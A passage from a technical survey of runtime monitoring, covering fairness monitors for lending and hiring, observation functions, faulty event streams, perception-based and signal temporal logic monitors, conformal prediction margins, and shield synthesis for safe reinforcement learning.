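A monitor for group fairness compares the probabilities with which a decision-maker approves members of two groups. Suppose a lender approves applicants from group A with probability 0.7 and applicants from group B with probability 0.5 for a year, then swaps the two rates for the next year. If each group has the same number of applicants in both years, the gap between the groups' average approval probabilities over the two years is zero, and the gap between the shares actually approved is probably close to zero. But at the end of the second year the current probabilities still differ by 20 percentage points, and at no time did applicants from the two groups have the same chance of approval.

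A monitor can compute outcome fairness exactly from the decisions. Lawyers and regulators may care about this figure in particular, since it describes what happened to people. Bias fairness and current fairness describe the lender's tendencies, and the monitor can estimate them only under some assumption about how the biases change. Cano and colleagues also ask for forecasts over a chosen number of future decisions.

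| Assumption about the biases | What a monitor can estimate |
|---|---|
| none | the share of approvals so far |
| they never change | all three measures, now and in the future |
| they follow a Markov chain with visible states | forecasts over a limited number of decisions |
| they follow a Markov chain with hidden states, whose speed of mixing is known | long-run averages |
| each outcome shifts them by a known amount | the current bias and the average bias so far |

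If the biases never change, forecasts can be very precise, because the past decisions are fixed. If the approval rate over the first 4,000 decisions is 0.62, the expected overall rate after 1,000 more is 0.62 ± 0.004.

### Decisions that change the population

A lender's decisions can change the applicants it sees later. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, a borrower's credit score rises by one point after a repaid loan, falls by one after a default, and stays the same after a refusal. The monitor tracks the difference between the two groups' average credit scores. An average of all the scores seen so far would lag behind the current average because it mixes old applicants with new ones.

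Henzinger and colleagues give the monitor a *change function*, which returns the effect of each event on the group's average. For example, in a group of *N* people, one repayment raises the average by 1/*N*. The monitor subtracts all earlier changes from each observed score. The average of these corrected scores estimates the group's initial average, and adding the total change gives an estimate of the current average.

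Suppose a group has 100 members, and its first three applicants have scores of 5, 3 and 6. The first two repay, which raises the group's average by 0.02 before the third applicant's loan. The corrected scores are 5, 2.99 and 5.98. Their average is 4.657, and adding back the 0.02 gives an estimate of 4.677 for the current average. The correction is small here, but it grows with the number of loans. If there are 200 more repayments than defaults, the group's average rises by two points, and if the rise is steady, the uncorrected average is about one point too low.

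Only the starting average is uncertain, and every applicant adds evidence about it, so the interval narrows even while the population keeps changing. For scores from 0 to 10 and 1,000 applicants per group, the published bound gives the gap to within ±1.9 points at 95% joint confidence. This interval is wide, but a standard sharper constant for bounded values would halve it. The guarantee is pointwise, so a monitor that raises alarms needs one of the repairs above.

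The method doesn't require knowledge of the lender's policy, but it does require a correct change function. If a default lowers a score by two points and the function assumes one, 200 defaults at a steady rate in a group of 100 leave the estimate about one point too high. The interval keeps narrowing around the wrong value, and nothing in the output shows the mistake. The method also requires immediate information about whether a borrower repays, though Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the reaction may lag behind the decision.

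The monitor was tested on simulated traces from ml-fairness-gym, a toolkit for studying the long-term effects of automated decisions. One simulated lender maximised its profit, and the other also equalised opportunity in each round of decisions. The monitor's estimates matched the true gap between groups throughout, and it processed each event in 3 microseconds on average. In the long run, the profit-maximising lender left a smaller gap in credit scores than the one that equalised opportunity. This may be because equalising opportunity leads to more loans for people in the disadvantaged group who are likely to default, and each default lowers the group's average score.

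In the second test, an allocator divides a limited number of inspectors, or other units of attention, among several locations. Each unit can discover one incident. More attention at a location leads to fewer incidents there at the next step, and no attention leads to more incidents. The monitor compares two locations by their *discovery probability*, the expected share of a location's incidents that the allocator finds.

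In the model, each location has one incident per step plus a random number of others that averages λ. With one unit of attention, the discovery probability is (1 − e^−λ)/λ, which is 63% for λ = 1 and 43% for λ = 2, so giving locations equal attention can still treat them unequally. The monitor first estimates λ, correcting for the known changes. For a fixed amount of attention, the discovery probability always falls as λ rises, so the monitor can calculate the interval for the discovery probability from the ends of the interval for λ.

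The tests used either five locations with six units of attention or ten locations with ten units. The policies were uniform, greedy, and greedy with a fairness constraint. The monitor tracked the changing gap in all the tests and took an average of 28 microseconds per event.

### Hidden states and missing group labels

An outside auditor may see each applicant's group and the decision, but not the credit score. The visible events then need not form a Markov chain, even if the full states do. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) uses two coins to explain the difficulty, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. The observer sees the tosses but not which coin was used. If someone picks a coin at random before every toss, half of all tosses are heads in the long run. If they pick a coin once and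 keep it, the observer sees either about 90% heads or about 10% heads, and never learns about the other coin.

They exclude the second case by requiring a connected chain that has already settled into its long-run proportions. A coin that rarely changes is still a problem, as Cano and colleagues point out. If the coin changes once in 1,000 tosses on average, an ordinary 95% interval after 500 tosses may be 0.90 ± 0.06, although the long-run share of heads is 0.5.

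The monitor therefore needs a known upper limit τ on the chain's *mixing time*, the number of steps it takes to forget where it started. For the frequency of a single visible event, the error after *t* events is

ε = √(9τ · ln(2/δ) / 2*t*).

The monitor needs 9τ times as many events as it would if the decisions were independent to reach the same precision. If τ is 10, 360,000 events give the same precision as 4,000 independent ones. An approval rate within a group is a ratio of two such frequencies, which widens the interval further. Henzinger and colleagues applied the method to a bank's lending, and a second, academic example confirmed that a tighter known limit on the mixing time gives narrower intervals. But someone has to supply this limit. It can't be estimated from a short trace, because a very slow change may not have happened yet.

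The chain also must not move in a fixed cycle. The simplified lending example violates this condition because it returns to its start state after every three events. Treating each application and its decision as a single event removes the problem.

In return, a specification can include the average of any bounded function over a short window of events, such as the salary of each new employee. A monitor can then compare the average starting salaries of women and men.

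*Monitoring of Static Fairness* resolves the ambiguity about the coin that someone picks once and keeps. It defines a system's fairness by the long-run averages on the trace that actually occurs, rather than the average over all possible traces. The coin's score, the frequency of heads minus the frequency of tails, is then 0.8 or −0.8 rather than 0. This seems right for a runtime monitor, since the applicants experience only one trace.

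All these monitors need each applicant's group as an input. Many organisations don't record ethnicity or similar attributes, and some may not be allowed to. Without these labels, a monitor can't compute even the gap in past outcomes. Guessing the group from a substitute, such as a person's name or address, usually makes the gap look smaller than it is. In the worked example, suppose the groups are equally large and the guess is wrong for a random 10% of each. The approval rates for the guessed groups are then 0.613 and 0.557, and the gap shrinks from 0.07 to 0.056. If the mistakes are not random, for example because the guess is more often wrong for rejected applicants, the measured gap can be too small or too large. The intervals are still valid for the guessed groups, but not for the real ones.

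### Outcomes that arrive years later

In real records, the applicant, decision and outcome arrive as separate events. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) uses the stream language RTLola to assemble them into complete rounds. The engineer specifies which events belong together, usually those that share a person's identifier. A parameterised stream for each person then adds that person's case to their group's counts once the case is complete.

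These monitors compare a single estimate with a threshold, without an interval. Early estimates would then cause many false alarms. If the first woman to apply for a job gets a rejection and the first man an offer, the estimated gap is 100 points. Baumeister and colleagues therefore start from a prior rate γ with weight κ and estimate each rate as

(successes + γκ) ÷ (cases + κ).

With γ = 0.5 and κ = 24, the estimates after the first two applicants are 48% and 52%.

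These settings were tested on a simulated company with an alarm threshold of ten points. A hiring system that accepted 50% of men and 50% of women caused no alarms. With a second system, which accepted 50% of men and 20% of women, the monitor raised alarms constantly from about the 85th time step onwards, and 85 steps were enough only because the gap was so large.

The formula has no error probability, so the engineer must choose κ and the threshold by simulation. Baumeister and colleagues simulated the assignment of seminar places with four algorithms, running each on 2,000 scenarios of 100 applicants. With a threshold of 0.1 and κ = 80, random assignment caused 187 times as many alarms as an algorithm that tries to equalise acceptance rates. With κ = 30, it caused only about six times as many. The researchers suggest choosing parameters that separate the algorithms clearly. This is an odd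 goal because random assignment favours nobody, so its alarms reflect only chance imbalances. Seminar places are also limited, so one student's success lowers the others' chances and the cases are not independent. Setting the prior to the ratio of places to applicants partly accounts for this.

In the same simulations, RTLola was faster than SQLite, an ordinary database, and RisingWave, a database designed for streams. With 500 applicants, SQLite needed more than 100 seconds for one of the specifications.

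For the test on real data, Baumeister and colleagues used risk assessments from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The assessments were made in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and the news organisation ProPublica had analysed them after the fact. Baumeister and colleagues replayed them in chronological order and checked *equalised odds*, which requires similar true positive rates and similar false positive rates across groups. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk.

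COMPAS predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, so a false positive can be confirmed only after two years without a new offence. The monitor therefore gave no verdict for the first two years. With κ = 100 and a threshold of ten points, it then took less than a month to detect unequal treatment of African-American and European-American defendants. The gap stayed far above the threshold afterwards.

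Baumeister and colleagues argue that a two-year wait matters little for a tool that stays in use much longer. Their argument is harder to accept for a learned system whose developer retrains it every year, because each verdict would concern a version no longer in use. Counting reoffenders as soon as they reoffend would give earlier figures for the true positive rate, but could be misleading if people with high scores tend to reoffend sooner. A monitor for demographic parity could run from the first day, since it needs only the scores, but it would not compare those scores with who reoffended.

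### The choice of metric

A monitor for demographic parity can also raise an alarm about decisions that treat the groups alike. Suppose one university department accepts 80% of its applicants and another accepts 20%, with the same rates for men and women. If 80 of 100 men apply to the first department and 80 of 100 women to the second, and the rest apply to the other department, the university accepts 68% of the men and 32% of the women, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Baumeister and colleagues also support *conditional statistical parity*, which compares acceptance rates only among people who share some legitimate factor, such as the department. In this example, the gap within each department is zero.

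Someone has to decide in advance which factors are legitimate. If the second department has fewer places because the university underfunds subjects that women choose, then conditioning on the department hides a disadvantage that demographic parity would reveal. Each added factor also splits the data into smaller groups. With ten departments of equal size, a monitor needs about ten times as many decisions to estimate each department's gap as precisely as the university-wide gap.

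A monitor cannot determine which fairness metric is appropriate, but it can evaluate several on the same trace with little extra computation. To keep a joint confidence of 95%, five metrics would each need a confidence of 99%. This makes a single Hoeffding interval about 20% wider, regardless of how many decisions the monitor has processed.

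## Turning a learned component's behaviour into events

Runtime monitors take propositions such as "pedestrian ahead" or "approved" as input, and these must first be derived from camera images, tool calls or log entries. Errors in this step can make the monitor's result wrong. For example, a fairness monitor that infers each applicant's group from an address checks fairness between the inferred groups, which may differ from the real ones.

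### What the monitor's view must preserve

The *observation function* maps the system's raw activity to the events that a monitor reads. Ferrando divides it into two steps. The first selects the parts of each raw event that the monitor may access, and the second translates them into the monitor's vocabulary. For example, the first step might hide the credential used for an approval, and the second might turn the rest into the proposition "approved". Either step can drop an event entirely.

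An observation function is *sufficient* for a question if any two histories that look the same to the monitor have the same correct answer. Let H be the set of histories that can occur, obs(τ) the monitor's view of a history τ, and b(τ) the correct answer after τ. The condition is

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′), for all τ and τ′ in H.

Ferrando proves that some function of the view gives the correct answer on every history in H if and only if this condition holds. If such a function exists, it gives the same answer for any two histories in H with the same view, so their correct answers are the same. Conversely, if the condition holds, a function can map each view to the correct answer for any history in H that produces it. The choice of history doesn't matter, because all histories in H with the same view have the same correct answer.

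Dropping events can violate the condition by changing a time bound. Suppose an agent may apply a fix only if one of the six events just before it is an approval. Consider two histories:

- approval, fix
- approval, seven diagnostic events, fix

The rule permits the first fix but not the second. If the observation function drops diagnostic events as irrelevant, the monitor receives "approval, fix" both times and permits both. Ferrando warns of this effect, in which filtering makes an approval look more recent than it is. Kekatos and colleagues found the reverse error, in which an export splits one action into several events and so stretches every window. The engineer can keep the diagnostic events, or state the bound in minutes and keep the timestamps. Dropping the diagnostic events is harmless if the workflow never runs more than five diagnostics between an approval and a fix, because H then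 contains no history in which the approval is too old.

Dropping a field from an event can do the same damage as dropping the whole event. Without a task identifier, approval for one incident looks the same as approval for another. If the information is unavailable, the monitor can reject every ambiguous request, but it will also reject some legitimate ones.

### Lost, repeated and reordered events

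Even when the observation function is sufficient, events can change on their way to the monitor. Messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and dropped telemetry from drones can cause spurious readings. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) model four such faults as changes to a finite part of the trace. A fault can remove an event, replace it with another, repeat it, or swap it with its neighbour. They ask which properties are immune to which faults. In the simplest sense, a property is immune to a fault if the fault never changes whether the trace satisfies the property.

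| Property | Loss | Corruption | Repetition | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F reply | can change | can change | immune | immune |
| No reply before the first request | can change | can change | immune | can change |
| X reply | can change | can change | can change | can change |
| GF reply | immune | immune | immune | immune |

A finite number of faults cannot change whether GF reply (replies occur infinitely often) holds, because the formula depends only on the infinite remainder of the trace, but no monitor can reach a verdict on it. Monitors can check bounded fairness conditions, but these are sensitive to faults, since a single lost reply can push a waiting client's counter past its limit.

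### Propositions from a neural network

When a neural network produces the propositions, some will be wrong even if every event arrives intact. Suppose a monitor checks that a car drives slowly whenever a pedestrian is ahead, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 5% of frames. To tolerate occasional misses, the engineer can set the monitor to treat a pedestrian as present if the detector reported one in any of the last three frames. The monitor then misses the pedestrian only after the detector has missed three frames in a row.

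If misses are independent, this happens with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Ten hours of video at ten frames a second contain 360,000 frames, and almost as many windows of three consecutive frames. If a pedestrian is ahead throughout, the expected number of windows with three misses is 360,000 ÷ 8,000 = 45.

But misses are rarely independent, because whatever hides a pedestrian in one frame, such as fog, glare or an unusual coat, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If the detector still misses 5% of frames overall but misses 80% of frames that follow a miss, the probability of three misses in a row is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2%.

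| Misses in a row | Expected windows, independent misses | Expected windows, clustered misses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 11,520 |
| 5 | 0.1 | about 7,400 |

Assuming that misses are independent gives an estimate that is too low by a factor of 256 for three misses, and a longer window barely helps if the misses are clustered. The two detectors have the same error rate per frame, so telling them apart requires counting the runs of misses in labelled video. The three-frame rule also makes false detections last longer. If the detector reports a non-existent pedestrian in 1% of empty frames, independently, the monitor will register one about 3% of the time.

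### How far a signal is from violation

A yes-or-no proposition hides how close the call was. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) avoids this by building formulas from conditions on measured numbers, such as "clearance is at least 1 metre". Besides the usual truth value, each formula has a *robustness*, a number that is positive if the signal satisfies the formula with room to spare and negative if it violates it. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the standard rules:

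- For "clearance ≥ 1", the robustness is the clearance minus 1.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in its time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.
- For φ U ψ, each step in the interval is a candidate for when ψ holds. A candidate's value is the smallest among ψ's robustness at that step and φ's robustness at the steps before it. The result is the largest candidate value.

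If the clearance over five steps is 3.0, 2.2, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.5 metres, the robustness of "always at least 1 metre" is 0.4 metres, the smallest margin, which occurs at the third step. Subtracting the threshold and taking the minimum cannot magnify an error, so if every measurement is within 0.3 metres of the truth, the true robustness is at least 0.1 metres and the property holds. If the measurements may be off by 0.5 metres, the verdict is uncertain.

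Missing a pedestrian, however, can cause a large error, because the measured clearance jumps to the distance of the next visible object, which may be 40 metres away. Robustness can also be a crude summary, since a brief dip to 0.1 gives the same value as an hour at 0.1. A formula that combines metres with metres per second compares different units unless the engineer rescales them.

### Temporal logics for perception output

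An object detector outputs a changing list of objects, each with a class, a position and a confidence score, rather than a fixed set of signals. Timed quality temporal logic (2018) was an early logic for such data. Its formulas can refer to individual objects and compare their classes and scores across frames. For example, a rule might require that an object classified as a cyclist with high confidence keep that class for the next five frames. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents an online monitor for this logic and its spatial extensions, and connects it to the driving simulator CARLA.

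Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, argue that the usual frame-by-frame scores are inadequate for a perception system in a vehicle. Their spatio-temporal perception logic adds spatial operators, and part of it allows offline monitoring in polynomial time. It can express basic sanity checks, such as that a parked car should not jump 20 metres between frames or that a pedestrian should not vanish in the middle of an empty road. Some of these checks need no correct labels, which makes them useful in operation, where nobody labels the images. But they only detect inconsistency, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in every frame will still pass.

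Some requirements are hard to state in terms of detected objects. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes *embedding temporal logic*, which applies formulas directly to a network's internal representation of an image. A proposition holds if the representation is within a learned distance of a reference. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* that this approach offers no certified bound on how often it is right.

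### Predicting the verdict with a guaranteed margin

*Conformal prediction* can supply such a bound, whatever network makes the predictions. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, applied it to *predictive monitoring*, which estimates during a run whether the system will violate a formula later. Their direct method has four steps:

1. **Train a predictor.** A neural network learns from recorded runs to predict the rest of a run from its beginning.
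2. **Measure its errors.** On *K* other runs, the calibration runs, the network predicts the future from the same point in time. For each run, the error is the predicted robustness minus the true robustness, so a positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
3. **Choose a quantile.** For a permitted failure probability δ, sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(*K* + 1)(1 − δ)⌉. This value, C, is the margin.
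4. **Subtract the margin.** During a new run, the monitor predicts the robustness and subtracts C. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true robustness is no lower than the result.

The proof assumes only that the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs. The new run's error is then equally likely to have any rank among all *K* + 1 errors, so it is at most C with probability at least 1 − δ. With 19 calibration runs and δ = 10%, C is the 18th smallest error. If C is 0.6 metres and the predicted robustness is 1.5, the guaranteed value is 0.9. If the predicted robustness is 0.4, the guaranteed value is −0.2, and the monitor cannot certify the run as safe. For δ = 5%, at least 19 calibration runs are necessary, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of calibration errors.

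Lindemann and colleagues tested this on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 metres for the next 200 time steps, or two seconds. They used 5,680 calibration runs and δ = 5%. The error stayed within the margin in 96 of 100 test runs, and every run that the monitor certified was safe. They also tested two self-driving controllers in CARLA on a lane-keeping rule, with 200 calibration runs each, and the error stayed within the margin in 95 of 100 test runs.

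Their indirect method puts a margin around every predicted future state, then computes the worst robustness within these margins. This shows which part of a formula is at risk and when. But the method divides the failure probability δ equally among the future steps. For the F-16, each of the 200 steps gets 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The 200 runs from CARLA were far too few, so only the direct method was practical there.

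### Which runs and moments the guarantee covers

The guarantee is an average over all runs and over the random choice of calibration runs, so it can hide poor performance on a particular kind of run. Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, use the example of a car at an intersection that may turn left, turn right or go straight, where only going straight is dangerous. If 90% of cars turn, and the interval is right for 98% of those but for only 20% of the cars that go straight, it is still right for 90.2% of cars overall.

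They train a generative model to produce possible futures, sort these by manoeuvre, and calibrate a separate interval for each manoeuvre. In four case studies, these intervals were much narrower than a single interval for all manoeuvres. However, each manoeuvre needs its own calibration data. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 examples, so a manoeuvre that occurs in 1% of recorded runs requires about 1,900 runs.

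An average guarantee can also hold while the monitor misses many violations. Hoxha and colleagues predicted robustness from images, using formulas about the past. In one of their tests on real driving data from Waymo, a safety condition held 96% of the time. The monitor had a 90% guarantee, and 98.5% of its "safe" verdicts were correct, but it certified 31.9% of the unsafe moments as safe. The guarantee allows errors at up to 10% of all moments, and only 4% were unsafe, so the monitor could have certified every unsafe moment as safe without violating the guarantee.

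The guarantee in that test applies to one randomly chosen moment in each run. Hoxha and colleagues also calibrated the monitor using the largest error in each calibration run, which gives a stronger guarantee that covers every moment of a run at once. The monitor then never certified an unsafe moment as safe in their tests, but it certified far fewer of the safe moments.

They compared two designs. One predicts seven current quantities from the images, such as the clearance in front, and evaluates formulas on the stored predictions. The other directly predicts the robustness of 70 simple temporal formulas and combines them with "and" and "or". The table shows the results for "the front clearance has been sufficient over the last *n* steps". This property was almost always true, including at almost every moment without a certificate.

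| Data and guarantee | *n* | Predicting current quantities: margin, certified | Predicting formulas: margin, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated crossing, one moment | 1 | 0.21, 98.6% | 0.33, 98.9% |
| Simulated crossing, one moment | 16 | 2.25, 60.0% | 0.56, 87.4% |
| Simulated crossing, whole run | 16 | 6.67, 36.2% | 5.61, 36.5% |
| Waymo, one moment | 1 | 0.91, 98.1% | 0.81, 98.1% |
| Waymo, one moment | 16 | 2.94, 74.4% | 1.91, 85.5% |
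| Waymo, whole run | 16 | 4.27, 65.5% | 8.78, 40.7% |

When checking a single moment, predicting formulas works better over long periods because its margin needs to cover only the error in the final result. The other design needs a margin that covers the worst of 17 predictions. For whole runs, Hoxha and colleagues write that predicting current quantities is again the better design on both datasets, but their figures show this only for Waymo.

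### When deployment differs from calibration

Conformal guarantees depend on the assumption that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, note that real systems frequently violate this assumption. Even a small difference can matter. When Zhao and colleagues calibrated a monitor on 500 runs of simulated drones with a reference speed of 6 and tested it on drones with a speed of 5.9, the ordinary margin held in fewer than the intended 80% of runs. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) had already reported the same kind of failure.

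Zhao and colleagues restore the guarantee by widening the margin. They assume a known limit ε on the *total variation distance* between the calibration and deployment distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. The monitor then uses roughly the 1 − δ + ε quantile of the errors instead of the 1 − δ quantile. In the drone test, ε was 0.172, so the margin came from about the 97th percentile rather than the 80th. With this margin, coverage in repeated experiments was centred above 80%.

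If ε is as large as δ, no finite margin works. For example, if δ is 20%, a 20% shift in probability could alone produce arbitrarily large errors in 20% of runs, the entire permitted failure rate. The method also requires knowing ε in advance. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from test runs to validate their method, but an engineer about to deploy a system usually has few such runs or none.

Wang and colleagues instead reweight the calibration data, using a small amount of data from deployment. If 10% of calibration runs took place at night but half of deployment runs do, each night run should count five times and each day run about 0.56 times. Reweighting can't help if the calibration data contain no night runs, or if the system behaves differently after deployment under the same conditions.

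A third approach adjusts the margin during operation. *Green SARC* (2026) applies this approach to cost limits for AI agents rather than to temporal formulas. A fixed margin set from short conversations covered 98.8% of cases in long ones, against a target of 90%, so it was too wide and the system rejected work needlessly. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which widens the margin after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success, brought coverage back to 90.0%. The method needs the true outcome soon after each prediction, and it guarantees only a long-run average. A monitor for rare collisions could correct its margin only after it had made errors.

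### Filling in states that nobody observed

Sometimes the property concerns something that no sensor detects, such as an internal fault. In *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta use a model of the system to infer it. The monitor keeps a *belief state*, the set of hidden states compatible with the observations so far. After each observation, it computes which states the system could have moved to and keeps only those that match the observation.

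The motivating example is a device with a light that blinks while it starts up. In a simplified version, starting takes at most three steps, after which the device either is ready, with a steady light, or has failed, with a light that keeps blinking. It can also fail earlier, but it cannot fail after it becomes ready. The property is that the device never fails.

| Step | Light | Possible hidden states | Verdict |
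|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blinking | starting | inconclusive |
| 2 | blinking | starting, failed | inconclusive |
| 3 | blinking | starting, failed | inconclusive |
| 4 | blinking | failed | violated |

If the light were steady at step 3, only "ready" would remain, and the verdict would be "satisfied". If it then blinked again, no state would fit, and the monitor would output *out of model*, the fourth verdict in Leucker's predictive monitor. Some wrong assumptions never lead to this verdict. For example, if the light can get stuck on steady and the model doesn't include this fault, the monitor will declare a failed device ready.

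The same monitor can reset its evaluation of a property while keeping the information it has gathered about the system. Suppose the property is that a fault never occurs, and the model allows at most one fault. After the fault, the verdict is "violated". If an operator repairs the system and resets the monitor, the verdict becomes "satisfied", because the monitor has kept the information that the only possible fault has already occurred. Restarting the monitor from its initial state would lose this information.

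A model can also make up for imprecise clocks. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, by Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, gives an example where the property requires an event a within 10 time units and no event b within 20. The monitor cannot observe b, but the model rules out b in the first time unit and for 10 units after every a. Suppose a occurs at time 0, again between 6 and 7, and again between 15 and 16. The first a rules out b until time 10, the second until at least 16, and the third until at least 25. The monitor can therefore output "satisfied" at time 16, although it knows the second and third times only to within one unit.

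In *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (2022), Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez treat each missing numerical value as an unknown in an equation. If a queue of unknown length *n* gains one request and loses another, its length is *n* + 1 − 1 = *n*. The monitor can confirm that the queue has not grown, which it could not do if it only marked the length as "unknown". They tested the method on car-emission software and heart-rate monitoring.

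These methods suggest a better way to use an uncertain detector. In a low-confidence frame, the observation function can report "unknown" instead of "no pedestrian", and the monitor keeps both possibilities in its belief state. If the detector detects a pedestrian in the frames before and after, and the model rules out anyone leaving the road and returning within a fifth of a second, the monitor can conclude that the pedestrian was there all along. A confident mistake is more harmful because it removes the true state from the belief state. The monitor may then report "out of model", but if the mistake is consistent with the model, the monitor will give a wrong verdict without warning.

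## From a verdict to an intervention

The monitors described so far output verdicts but don't intervene in the system. To prevent harm, a monitor has to reach its verdict before an action takes effect, and some part of the system has to hold the action back until the verdict is ready. A *shield* is a monitor that can block or replace an action before it takes effect.

### Four conditions for prevention

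Ferrando gives four conditions under which blocking is enough to enforce a rule. The rule is a set L of permitted sequences of completed actions. L must contain the empty sequence and every prefix of each sequence in it, which makes the rule a safety property. The conditions are:

1. Every action that has an effect passes through a checkpoint that can hold it back.
2. Checks and effects happen one at a time, so each check uses the actual sequence of completed actions.
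3. The monitor rejects every action that would take the sequence outside L, and the checkpoint waits for its verdict.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, stops the action.

The proof is by induction. At the start the completed sequence is empty, so it is in L. Suppose the completed sequence *u* is in L and the system requests an action *x*. If the checkpoint blocks *x*, the sequence is still *u*. If *x* goes through, the fourth condition implies that the monitor did not reject it, and the third then implies that *u* followed by *x* is in L. The completed sequence is therefore always in L.

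Meeting the proof's conditions is harder than following the proof. Suppose no customer may withdraw more than $10,000 a month. A maintenance tool that writes directly to the account database bypasses the checkpoint. If two requests for $6,000 from one customer arrive together and the monitor checks both before either is complete, both pass. If the observation function drops the currency, the monitor may accept an amount that is too large. And if the monitor crashes, a checkpoint that allows actions when it gets no verdict will let every action through.

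The third condition may require more than one monitor. Ferrando scripted 34 requests to an agent's tools, six of them unsafe. One monitor checked approvals and timing, and another checked the content and destination of reports. Each blocked four of the unsafe requests, and together they blocked all six and none of the 28 safe ones.

### Attempted and completed actions

Blocking an action prevents its effect, but the attempt remains in the trace. Suppose a monitor checks that nobody ever requests a payment without approval. The trace up to and including the first such request is a bad prefix, so the verdict stays "violated" from then on, even if the checkpoint blocked the payment. If the checkpoint blocks everything while the verdict is "violated", it will also block later payments that have approval.

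A *recoverable gate* instead asks whether the current request is permissible, given what has actually happened so far.

| Event | Monitor of attempts | Recoverable gate |
|---|---|---|
| payment requested without approval | violated, payment blocked | payment blocked |
| approval given | violated | no decision needed |
| payment requested again | violated, payment blocked | payment allowed |

Stopping permanently after one attempt can be the right choice, for example if the attempt suggests that someone has taken over the system. Otherwise the gate is more useful, and a separate monitor can keep the record of attempts for an audit. Ferrando warns against resetting the monitor after each blocked request, because a reset deletes history that the rule still depends on. If the bank had frozen an account, a reset would delete the record of the freeze, and the next payment would go through.

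### Synthesising a shield

For a payment, blocking means that nothing happens. A moving car keeps moving, so a checkpoint that rejects only the final, fatal action comes too late. As Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, point out, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge. They adapted an earlier method of Bloem and colleagues to *reinforcement learning*, in which a policy learns from rewards by trial and error. Their procedure constructs a shield before training starts:

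1. Translate the safety property into a *safety automaton*, a finite automaton that enters an error state at the end of every bad prefix.
2. Write an abstract model of the environment, which lists what can follow each action. It may be coarse, but it must include everything the real environment can do.
3. Combine the two into a game between the system, which chooses actions, and the environment, which chooses among the outcomes that the model allows. The system loses if the play reaches an error state.
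4. Find the *winning region*, the set of states from which the system can avoid errors forever. To do this, delete the error states, then keep deleting every state in which each action could lead to a deleted state. The states that remain are the winning region.
5. In each winning state, allow exactly the actions that lead to another winning state whatever the environment does.

Consider a robot on a grid of eight cells.

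| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row (T) | floor | ice | ice | pit |
| Bottom row (B) | start | floor | floor | goal |

At each step the robot stays or moves to a neighbouring cell. On ice it may slide one cell to the right instead, whatever action it chose. The safety property is that it never enters the pit, T4. Every action from T3 may end in the pit, so the procedure deletes T3. Every action from T2 may end in T3, so it deletes T2 as well. The robot can safely stay in each of the other five cells, so they form the winning region.

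| Cell | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | stay, down | right |
| B1 | stay, up, right | none |
| B2 | stay, left, right | up |
| B3 | stay, left, right | up |
| B4 | stay, left | up |

A shield that checked only the next state would allow the robot to enter T3, since T3 is not the pit, but the robot would then have no safe action. The winning region rules this out because every state in it has at least one allowed action.

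Alshiekh and colleagues work through a larger case, a 100-litre water tank. Up to two litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Their game has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow with no outflow could then fill the tank.

They also prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model and the observations so far, a violation could follow whatever the policy did next.

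A shield can act before or after the policy chooses. A *pre-shield* gives the policy a list of allowed actions. A *post-shield* checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe, so it also works with a policy that has finished training. Ferrando's proof covers only allowing and blocking actions, not replacing them. But a post-shield always picks its replacement from the allowed actions, so the system stays in the winning region.

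In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues computed shields for three small problems, two grid worlds and a simulated car, in two seconds or less. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shields for larger problems remain difficult to compute. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) speeds up construction by splitting the model into parts and computing their shields in parallel.

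### Making a delayed event happen

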